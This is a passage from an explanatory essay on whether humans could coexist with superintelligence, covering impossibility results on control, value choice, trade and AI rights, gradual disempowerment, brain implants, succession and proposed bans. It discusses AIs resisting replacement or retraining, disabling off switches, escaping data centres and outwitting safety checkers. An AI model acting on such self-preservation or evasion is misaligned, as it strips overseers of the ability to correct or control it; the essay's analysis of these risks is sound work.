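- Under *aligned* control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under *delegated* control, it doesn't wait for orders, and stops at a gym because it thinks the passenger needs exercise.

The first car is dangerous because it does exactly what it is told. The last may be very good for the passenger's health, but the passenger no longer controls it. Yampolskiy argues that every arrangement gives up some safety or some control, and that a superintelligence would make either loss much more serious.

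He also offers a short proof that explicit control is impossible. A machine given the order "Disobey!" cannot obey it without disobeying, or disobey it without obeying. The proof is valid but establishes very little, because no soldier could carry out that order either, and armies still manage to control soldiers.

One of the more substantial results is that no program can always tell whether any given program would ever do harm. Suppose such a program, Checker, existed. A programmer could write a new program that runs Checker on its own code, does harm if Checker labels it safe, and stops without doing harm if Checker labels it harmful. Checker would be wrong either way. Yampolskiy adds that people cannot predict exactly what a mind much cleverer than theirs will do, since anyone who could would be just as clever.

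He and Mario Brcic collected such results in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021). They concluded that theorems like the one about Checker rule out a 100% guarantee of security. They also found that some impossibility theorems were too specialised, or relied on too many hidden assumptions, to be much use in understanding AI in practice.

The usual reply is that safety is worth having even if it isn't certain. Fred Cohen showed in the 1980s, by an argument much like the one above, that no program can detect every possible computer virus, but antivirus software is still useful. The theorem about Checker concerns all possible programs, but developers need to check only the ones they plan to run, and they can refuse to run any they can't show to be safe. People can predict that a chess program will beat them without predicting any of its moves, so they might know that a superintelligence would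 treat them well without knowing how.

AI companies already argue about safety in terms of likelihood. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that severe, undetected misalignment throughout its models is "very unlikely". It gives several separate arguments for this, but rates some of them as showing only that the problem is "somewhat unlikely". The limitations it lists include that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and may recognise tests more often.

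In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yampolskiy compared making a superintelligence safe to building a "perpetual safety machine", because it would have to stay safe for as long as it existed. A constant 1% chance of disaster each year would leave a 37% chance of getting through a century. But the risk could fall over time. If it began at 1% a year and halved every decade, perhaps because each generation of trustworthy AI helped to build a safer one, the total risk over all future time would be about 18%. That is still frightening, but it shows that the need for permanent safety does not by itself make the task impossible.

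The comparison with antivirus software also has a weakness, because viruses do not usually understand the software that looks for them. A superintelligence that wanted to get past its safeguards would search for the rare cases they missed, so a flaw that would almost never matter by accident could become serious. Most proposals therefore try to make the machine want to cooperate instead of relying on a checker to catch it. Yampolskiy's theorems show that nobody could have a general method for proving that an arbitrary machine has such values, but they do not rule out that such a machine could exist.

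### Whose values

Even with a perfect training method, somebody would have to choose the values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) taught each of two models a different document about what its values were supposed to be, then gave both identical training in how to behave. The models adopted different values. If the method worked equally well on a superintelligence, the few people who wrote its document could affect everyone on Earth.

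Russell would avoid this by having machines learn from everybody's preferences, but "what people want" may have no single answer. Suppose one voter prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and a third C to A to B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever option the machine picks, a majority would rather have another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no way of combining rankings avoids all such difficulties. A machine could do better by measuring how strongly people feel, but comparing one person's feelings with another's is itself a moral judgment. Some preferences are also malicious, and Russell discusses whether a machine should count the pleasure someone takes in a neighbour's misfortune.

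In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested aiming at *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. This might remove disagreements that come from ignorance but not others, and nobody can check the answer because the improved people do not exist. The AI researcher evhub would find it a close call whether to trust the extrapolated values of an ordinary person or those of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, and would probably pick Claude, which would alarm many people.

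Yampolskiy has proposed giving each person their own simulated universe, run as that person wishes, so that nobody's values would need to prevail over anyone else's. This avoids Arrow's problem, but a superintelligence would have to run the simulations, and Yampolskiy believes that nobody could control it.

A simpler alternative is to build a machine that obeys its owner, but the owner would then have more power than any government has ever had. A machine that acts on its own good values would refuse to help a tyrant, but it might also refuse correction if those values turned out to be wrong. Anthropic's constitution attempts a compromise in which Claude has good values of its own but, for now, does not undermine legitimate human oversight, even when it disagrees. This protects people from mistakes in the model's values, but it makes them rely on whoever oversees the model.

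Humans may be able to coexist with a superintelligence without first settling every ethical question. Most people, whatever their religion or politics, want to stay alive and run their own lives, and a superintelligence that respected those two wishes could leave many other disputes to the people having them. It could not avoid every dispute, though. If one country ran its own affairs in a way that threatened lives in another, the superintelligence would have to take a side or stand by, and either choice would reflect somebody's values.

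## Whether trade and law could keep the peace

People don't need shared values to live in peace. Rival companies, and countries with different religions, mostly trade with one another and handle disputes through courts or diplomacy, because they would lose more than they gained by fighting. Some economists and lawyers hope that humans and AIs with different goals could do the same. Coexistence would then depend less on giving a superintelligence the right values and more on whether people had anything to sell it and whether each side could trust the other to keep a bargain.

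### Comparative advantage

An AI that did every job better than people could still have a reason to hire them. As the economist David Ricardo explained in 1817, trade depends on *comparative advantage*, which belongs to whoever gives up the least other work by doing a job.

Suppose an AI can make 1,000 designs or 100 meals in an hour, and a human can make one design or two meals. A "meal" stands for any manual job useful to the AI, such as replacing parts in a data centre.

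| | Designs per hour | Meals per hour | Cost of one meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 designs |
| Human | 1 | 2 | half a design |

If they trade five designs for each meal, both gain. The human works for an hour to make two meals and trades them for ten designs, which would have taken the human ten hours to make. The AI gives up ten designs for the two meals, instead of the 20 it would give up by making the meals itself.

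An AI would gain from trading with people only if it were short of something. It can copy itself, so it doesn't run out of hours as a person does, but each copy needs chips. The economist Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep well-paid work if AI faces a limit like this and they don't. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI with too few chips would gain by paying people to do tasks that would otherwise occupy its chips.

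The argument fails when humans and AIs need the same resources, such as the land and energy that both people and data centres use. If a meal trades for five designs, the AI gains ten designs, or the value of one meal, from an hour of human work. If the land and energy that sustain the human could run a machine that makes more than one meal an hour, the AI would gain more by taking them, ignoring what it would lose in a fight. If the machine could make more than two, the human could not compete even by working for free.

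Yudkowsky makes this objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by MIRI, the organisation he runs with Soares. He accepts Ricardo's arithmetic but points out that it assumes both traders continue to exist. European settlers could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but they often valued the land more than the trade. People also could not count on buying the small share of sunlight that he expects a superintelligence to refuse them, because they would have to offer something it valued more than the light and could not get elsewhere for less.

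*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes Smith's concession that AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. He thinks governments would respond by taxing those owners or limiting AI's energy use. They might, but then people would depend on governments for their survival rather than on comparative advantage.

### What happened to the horses

Something like this has already happened to working horses. The number of horses in the United States had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. A horse could pull as much in 1950 as in 1910, and it presumably still had a comparative advantage at something. But once tractors and lorries could do the same work, a horse's labour was often worth less than its feed, so owners kept fewer horses.

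Human wages could follow the same path. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett gives a one in three chance that wages will fall too low to live on within 20 years, and two in three within a century. He argues that AI could multiply the supply of labour much faster than the supply of things like land can grow. Suppose, for illustration, that output is proportional to labour^0.7 × land^0.3. If AI multiplies the labour force by 1,000 and land stays fixed, an hour of work is worth 1,000^(−0.3) times as much as before, or about an eighth. Technology would have to become about eight times as productive to keep wages where they were.

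Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, replies that people are unlikely to share the horses' fate. He argues that AIs are imperfect substitutes for people, whereas engines were close substitutes for horses. He adds that people can use new technology to become more productive, and that they own the AIs, so they will spend some of the profits on things other people make. He accepts an objection to his earlier essay, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, that guaranteed work might not pay enough to eat.

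The first two differences will matter less as AI improves. An AI that can do everything a person can is a close substitute by definition, and it can use the new technology too. Ownership is a much better reason for hope, because people, unlike horses, can own the machines that replace them. As Barnett points out, people could live on dividends, welfare or charity even if their wages fell to nothing. But they would then need a superintelligence, or whoever commanded it, to respect their property when it no longer needed their work.

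### The case for giving AIs rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose protecting human property by letting AIs own property too. They start from present law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the AI has a reason to resist because it can't pursue its own goals once it is replaced. Because the police and the army would side with the company, the AI also has a reason to treat humans in general as opponents.

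Salib and Goldstein model conflict between humans and AI as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice for itself leaves both worse off. In their model that choice is to attack, which for humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

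If humans leave the AI alone, its payoff is 5,000 for attacking and 3,000 for keeping the peace. If they attack, it gets 1,000 for fighting back and nothing otherwise. The AI therefore does better by attacking whatever the humans do, and the same is true of the humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each 3,000. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects to be switched off.

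Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be deleted would be too fragile to keep the peace, because it takes something from humans and gives it to the AI. Suppose attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They could get 3,000 by leaving the AI alone, so they would have no reason to choose the arrangement. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep a promise that required them to give up so much.

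Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. A treaty in which both sides promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, since a breach might leave no court to enforce it, but a court can enforce an ordinary sale. An AI might supply a vaccine in return for computing time, then make more such deals. If every deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful attack.

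Once trade is worth more than an attack, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Keeping the peace is now the best reply to peace, but attacking is still the best reply to an attack. Suppose peace is worth V to each side, and one side thinks the other will attack with probability q. Peace is the better choice if:

(1 − q) × V > 1,000 × q + 5,000 × (1 − q)

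If V is 5,001, q must be below 0.1%, so trust must be almost total. If V is 6,000, q can be as high as 50%, and if V is 10,000, as high as 83%. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak, as a sacrifice to show that humans intend to cooperate.

The model may make peace look easier than it is because it ignores that traders usually value later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including this discount would generally just mean more trades were needed, but that is true only if the discount is small. If the first deal is worth 3 and each later deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, all future deals together are worth 3/0.001, or 3,000, and no number of them will match the value of an attack. With millions of deals a day, the discount on each might be tiny, so this problem does not refute the argument.

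The other problem is harder to avoid. The article acknowledges that cooperation works in its model only if trade has no known end. If both sides know when trade will stop, each has a reason to attack just before then, and therefore to attack even earlier in case the other does. A steadily improving AI could create such a deadline, because everyone might foresee a time when it would no longer need people.

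Evidence from human conflicts gives the proposal some support. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these were conflicts among people, who could hurt one another and whose relative strength changed slowly. Even among people, trade can fail to keep the peace, as it did between Britain and Germany in 1914.

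### How much power the argument allows

Salib and Goldstein sort AIs by power. Humans can control weak ones without giving them rights. Very powerful ones could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing, and rights would make no difference to them. Their proposal covers the AIs in between, which might win a war but would risk heavy losses.

They think this middle range is wide. An AI could be far more intelligent than any human and still fear losing its chip factories. In their example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% on average from fighting, so it should prefer any peaceful division that gives it more. The same arithmetic extends to stronger AIs.

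| AI's chance of winning | AI's expected share from war | Humans' expected share from war | Share humans could get in a peaceful deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% to 60% |
| 90% | 72% | 8% | 8% to 28% |
| 99% | 79.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% to 20.8% |

Even an AI that is almost sure to win a war against humans can gain from a deal, because war destroys things it wants. But the smaller the humans' chance of winning, the smaller the share they might have to accept. If war destroyed nothing, an AI with a 99% chance of winning would have no reason to offer them more than 1% of what is in dispute.

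Keeping the peace would therefore mean ensuring that AIs would lose a lot by going to war. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off switch that works some of the time, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. People could manage without such chips much more easily than AIs could. But the system might go off by mistake, or an AI might find and disable it before attacking.

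They would also deny AIs some rights that people have. AIs could not copy themselves freely, keep their activities private or improve themselves without human oversight, and the law could forbid them from buying weapons or political influence. The limit on self-improvement would be hard to enforce because companies already use AI to build better AI. If an intelligence explosion took AI from the middle range to overwhelming power within a year, the rights would only have delayed a conflict until humans were sure to lose it.

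### Whether rights would disarm humans

Giving AIs rights could also make them harder to stop. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) warns that even safety testing, which can involve confining an AI and showing it invented situations, might violate its rights. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights often conflict and courts balance them. For example, people have a right to liberty, but the police can arrest a dangerous suspect and justify it to a judge afterwards. A similar procedure could allow an emergency shutdown of an AI.

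The reply is convincing for AIs that humans can still switch off. How much power humans give up by granting the rights also depends on what AIs may own. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving each AI inalienable ownership of its weights and of the computing power it needs to exist. That would reassure the AI, but it would take away the owner's current right to retrain or delete it, which is the main legal means of correcting a mistake.

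Salib and Goldstein expect people to withdraw the rights quickly if AIs do something frightening. They may be right, but an AI could expect this too, and it would have less reason to rely on rights that people can easily withdraw.

### Several AIs checking one another

Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player in the model, partly because millions of copies with the same goals might act together. If AIs had different goals, they might restrain one another. *Against Coercion* argues that such AIs would value a legal order as protection from one another as well as from humans. An AI that seized human property would then weaken the rules that protected its own property.

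This is a real incentive, but AIs could protect one another's property without protecting ours. Many human societies have had reliable courts for citizens and none for slaves. A balance among strong powers doesn't always help the weak either. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved the balance among themselves by dividing up Poland. Belgium did better after 1839, when the great powers guaranteed its neutrality because none wanted a rival to control the country, though the guarantee failed in 1914.

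Yudkowsky answers that several superintelligences that don't care about humans will be no more generous than one. He expects at least one of them to want all the sunlight, because companies will keep building more ambitious AIs even if some are easygoing. An AI that did care about humans could defend them if it were strong enough. People would have a better chance with ten AIs than with one if the AIs' values differed, but AIs that came from similar training might all share the same fault.

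### Losing influence without a fight

Humans could lose their influence even if no AI attacked anyone or broke a law. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on what they want. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

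AI could remove these needs one at a time. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision loses business to a faster rival. A government that can tax AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens, and one with automated police doesn't have to worry that officers will refuse to fire on a crowd. This could happen even if each AI does exactly what its user asks. People could still vote, but politicians might rely on AI to tell them what the laws mean and which new ones to pass.

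Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas that badly harmed their believers have usually died out with them, which limited the damage. But an ideology that spread among AIs could survive without living believers. AI companions might also replace some of the friendships through which people now form their opinions and organise.

In what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative* disempowerment, people might be richer than ever but control a shrinking part of the economy. *Absolute* disempowerment would be worse, because AIs could outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed by a system they neither understand nor influence.

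Oil states are the nearest existing example, since their governments can fund themselves with oil money instead of taxes. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes this comparison but says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have given their citizens a fairly comfortable life but very little say in government. They are a better example of relative disempowerment than of starvation. Norway had been a democracy for decades before it found oil, and its voters still control the government.

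The process has barely begun. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, reports payroll data showing fewer early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but describes the overall evidence as mixed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete first with teams of humans and AIs, and only later with AIs working alone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. Progress has shown little sign of stopping since they wrote, but a serious accident or a political backlash could still interrupt it.

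People can rely on AI without losing power to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or take back the authority. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose that ability too. A patient who lets a surgeon operate, for example, keeps control of their life as long as they can eventually leave the hospital.

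### Owning the machines

The most practical reply is that people could own the AI economy and live on its profits. Raising the money need not be hard. If AI increased world output tenfold from roughly $100 trillion a year, a 5% tax would provide about $6,000 a year for each of eight billion people, even if nobody had a job.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that dividends or a basic income could support people, but think this would move the problem from the economy to the state. Workers can strike or refuse to pay taxes, but people who live on a government payment have much less to withhold, and the government can threaten to stop paying them. Owning shares directly would give them more independence, provided the courts still enforced their claims. European landowners lived on rents for centuries without doing much useful work, but they also controlled armies and courts. The Russian nobility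 lost its land almost as soon as it lost that control in 1917.

Giving AIs property rights would make ownership a weaker defence for humans. Suppose AIs begin with 1% of the world's wealth and their wealth grows by 20% a year, while everyone else's grows by 5%. AIs would own half of the world's wealth after about 34 years, even if they never stole anything and every trade made both sides richer. Property rights meant to prevent a war could therefore speed up humans' gradual loss of control.

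*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes letting AIs run their own corporations, answers that governments could tax the AIs and give the money to people who lose their jobs. Taxes might discourage AIs from working less than they discourage people, since AIs may not want leisure. In the example, a tax that took three-quarters of the AIs' gains would cut their growth to 5% and hold their share at 1%. Humans would also keep the vote and the power to regulate AI. But AIs and their owners would have strong reasons to lobby against such a tax, and more money to spend on lobbying each year, so the tax would be easiest to pass while they still own little.

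## Merging with machines, accepting successors, or not building them

Taxes, property rights and off switches are ways for humans to live alongside a separate and much more capable mind. Some people doubt that such arrangements could last. Elon Musk and the inventor Ray Kurzweil want to join human minds to machines so that there is no separate mind to live with. The computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks people should accept machines as their successors. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would ban building a superintelligence.

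### Joining brains to computers

Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that AI would reach the human level by 2029 and that people would have merged with far more powerful machines by 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He expects tiny robots to enter the brain through its blood vessels during the 2030s and connect the cortex to computers outside the body. The added computing power would then be part of the person, much as the cortex is now.

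Musk co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, partly because he thinks even a harmless superintelligence would leave people behind unless they had a much faster link to it. He argues that a person with a phone is already part machine, but that the connection is very slow because people send information with their thumbs.

Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, received an implant with 1,024 electrodes in January 2024, and about 20 people had one by early 2026. Most are paralysed, and they use the implants to move a cursor, play games or control a robotic arm by thought. Other implants turn attempted speech into text. A team at the University of California, Davis, reported in 2024 that one of these let a man who could no longer speak clearly communicate at about 32 words a minute, with roughly 97% of the words correct. These devices restore abilities their users had lost, and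 none has yet made anyone cleverer than other people.

| Link | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Arbaugh's cursor control, at its best | about 8 |
| Speech | about 39 |
| A good home internet connection | 100 million |
| The network link of one AI chip in a data centre | 400 billion |

The speech figure comes from a 2019 comparison of 17 languages. By these figures, talking to a computer is about five times faster than using Arbaugh's implant, and the chip's link is 50 billion times faster.

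More electrodes might not close the gap. Arbaugh's implant already records about 200 million bits a second (1,024 electrodes × 20,000 readings × 10 bits), but only a few of those bits express anything he has decided to do. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that people act on about 10 bits a second in activities as varied as typing and solving a Rubik's cube. They expect Musk's brain to communicate through an implant at that rate too, so a telephone would serve him nearly as well. An implant might avoid this limit by exchanging signals with the brain before the brain narrows them down to a decision, but nobody has shown that a person could use such an exchange.

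The biological half might also contribute very little. For some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a strong player with a computer could beat a computer playing alone. Chess programs are now so good that a human partner is more likely to spoil their moves than improve them. A human partner is also slow. Suppose a job takes 1,000 decisions, one after another, and a machine makes each in a hundredth of a second. The machine alone would finish in ten seconds. If it refers one decision in ten to a person who takes two seconds over each, the job takes 209 seconds. A company under pressure from rivals would soon stop referring decisions to people.

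Musk replies that the human half doesn't have to be clever. The older parts of the brain produce hunger, fear and affection, and the cortex, which does most of the difficult thinking, spends much of its time serving them. AI could be another layer that serves both. But the cortex evolved together with the older parts and dies if they do. An AI layer could keep running without the human, so somebody would still have to train it to pursue what the human wants. If that training failed, a hostile machine would have a direct connection to people's brains.

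Merging therefore still requires giving machines the right values, and it also requires AI to progress slowly enough for brain-implant surgery to keep up. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, hardly anyone will have an implant. A superintelligence that already cared about people could later develop much better implants for those who wanted them, so merging is easier to imagine as a benefit of a safe superintelligence than as protection against an unsafe one.

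### Copying a brain

Uploading would remove the slow biological half. Technicians would scan a brain in enough detail to run a working simulation of it on a computer. The simulation could think faster as computers improved, and could copy itself.

In 2024 an international team published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The following year another team published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with around 500 million synapses. The mapping produced 1,600 terabytes of data. A human brain has about 1.2 million times that volume, so recording it in the same detail would take about two billion terabytes. The method also requires cutting a dead brain into very thin slices. If the largest volume anyone could map grew tenfold every five years, which is only a guess, mapping a whole human brain would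 become possible in about 30 years. AI might shorten that considerably.

A wiring diagram also leaves out a lot, including the strength of many connections, but it is still surprisingly useful. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simulation from the fly's wiring, using model neurons not much more complicated than those of 1943, and it correctly predicted which neurons make a fly start feeding when it tastes sugar. The result gives some support to the hope that a fairly crude copy would be enough, but a feeding reflex is much simpler than a memory or a personality.

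An upload could do what its original did if substrate independence holds, but it would be conscious only if Chalmers is right that a silicon brain would be. On Searle's view, giving up one's brain for an upload would be suicide. Even if Chalmers is right, the upload might not be the same person as the original. A scan that left the original alive would produce two people who remembered the same childhood, and the original would probably still not want to die. Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is that someone continues your memories and character, and that it matters less whether this person is strictly you. People who find that convincing have much more reason to want an upload than people who don't.

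### Accepting successors

Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he gave a four-step argument that AI, or humans enhanced by it, will inevitably take over from people as they are now:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
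3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain the most resources and power.

Sutton also thinks people should welcome this. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he describes AI as an "inevitable next big step" in the history of the universe and urges people to meet it bravely. He compares the machines to children, whom good parents raise with care but do not expect to control for life. Moravec made the same comparison in the title of his 1988 book, *Mind Children*. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton also argues that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be wrong.

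The moral case for accepting machine successors is stronger than it may sound. If a machine could have experiences as rich as a person's, it is hard to see why being made of silicon should make its life count for less. Most people would also be glad to learn that their distant descendants will be wiser and live very differently.

The four steps do not support that case, however, because something can be inevitable and still be bad. Everyone dies eventually, but that does not excuse killing them. The first step is also weaker than it looks, because countries that agreed on very little have limited nuclear tests and phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

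The comparison with children fails because people choose to have children, whereas nobody has asked the world's eight billion people whether they want successors, and a few AI companies could decide for all of them. Children also don't usually take their parents' property or end their lives. Most of this objection would not apply if people lived out their lives in comfort and freely chose to have fewer children. The machines might then inherit the Earth without wronging anyone, but Sutton's fourth step gives no reason to expect them to wait for that.

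The successors' lives might also have no value. Bostrom has described a future full of technological marvels with nobody conscious to enjoy them, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Even conscious machines might suffer, or spend a billion years on something pointless, such as counting sand. Sutton's optimism depends on greater intelligence bringing better goals, or at least worthwhile ones, but according to the orthogonality thesis it doesn't have to. Faggella takes the problem more seriously than most supporters of succession. In *Richard Sutton*, an episode of a podcast about what should come after humanity, he asks how people should define and create a "worthy" successor.

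Even someone who wanted humans to give way to machines would have good reason to wait until that question was answered. If the successors could flourish for a billion years, taking another century to make sure they would do so would use up a ten-millionth of that time, while handing the world to the wrong machines could lose all of it.

### Banning superintelligence

Researchers at MIRI, the organisation Yudkowsky and Soares run, have drafted a treaty to enact the ban the two men want. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training GPT-4 took about 21 times the upper limit, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times. People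 could still use existing models, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored building.

The draft would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. It acknowledges that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argues that this ban is necessary because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. Suppose a powerful home computer performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3×10²¹ in a year. After a little more than five years of such progress, that computer could do in a year what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, so governments would have to monitor people's homes.

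A broader group has asked for a ban without saying how to enforce one. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it:

1. There must be "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
2. Superintelligence must also have "strong public buy-in".

The institute released it on 22 October 2025, and by July 2026 it had more than 71,000 signatures. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon among the supporters, and the Future of Life Institute also lists the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. The second condition directly addresses the consent objection to Sutton, because it would forbid even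 a safe superintelligence that the public did not want. Neither condition sets a threshold for agreement. Estimates of the danger range from almost nothing to near certainty, so a broad scientific consensus may be a long way off.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project favors delaying superintelligence but still building it. Its scenario *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A" and published in July 2026, describes what the group thinks governments should do rather than what it expects them to do. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

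Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the deal would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace existing ones through sales records and power use. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can check what the other is doing. Companies keep improving AI up to a limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts, and spend years using huge numbers of these AIs to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. Guards, monitoring and slow data links are meant to keep the AIs inside their data centres even if they try to leave.

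Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that in the scenario only 8% of Americans still have paid work by about 2036, and everyone receives a dividend from the AI economy. Around 2040, people give AIs they have come to trust the final say over nuclear weapons, though elected leaders still make ordinary policy. So even this plan eventually relies on machines having good values, but it gives people more time to make sure that they do.

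Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5% to 20%. Even if they did, Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he calls playing Russian roulette with everyone. He recommends the plan because he considers the alternatives worse.

### Agreed limits, and how to measure them

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the two do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it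 or what would happen to a company that broke it. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. The delay is short, but unlike a statement of principle, it required the company to give something up.

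Setting a limit requires a measurement, and OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. At each point in a test passage, the model gives a probability p to the word that actually comes next. The *loss* is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e^loss. A model that always gives the right word a probability of ¼ has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing at random among four words. A lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI's scores support its sense of urgency. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous few years.

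Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure in a November article, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishes Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomes the idea of shared measures. But he argues that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit, because it ignores reinforcement learning, which companies held to such a limit would put more effort into. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

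A limit on perplexity might still slow AI a good deal. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among models anyone can download, those with equal perplexity improved over time at about half the overall pace. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, freezing perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any word containing one, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes any limit. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and his co-authors also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and could then advance suddenly once the limit was lifted.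 They still support the proposal as a first standard that others could improve.

### Rivals, hidden chips and lost cures

The most common objection to all these plans is that a country that stops will lose to one that doesn't. Whether that justifies racing depends on how dangerous the race is. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that winning a race to superintelligence is worth 10 to a country, losing it is worth 0 and a joint pause is worth 4. Two evenly matched countries that race each have a 50% chance of winning, and there is a risk r that the winner's AI kills everyone, which also counts as 0. Racing is then worth 5 × (1 − r) to each, so both prefer the pause if r is above 20%. But a country that secretly raced while the other paused would get 10 × (1 − r), which is more than the 4 it would get from pausing if r is below 60%.

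If both governments put the risk below 20%, neither will want a treaty. If both put it above 60%, they hardly need one. Between those figures, where Christiano's "coin flip" falls, each would gladly sign a treaty but would cheat if it could, so the treaty would work only if each could verify the other's compliance.

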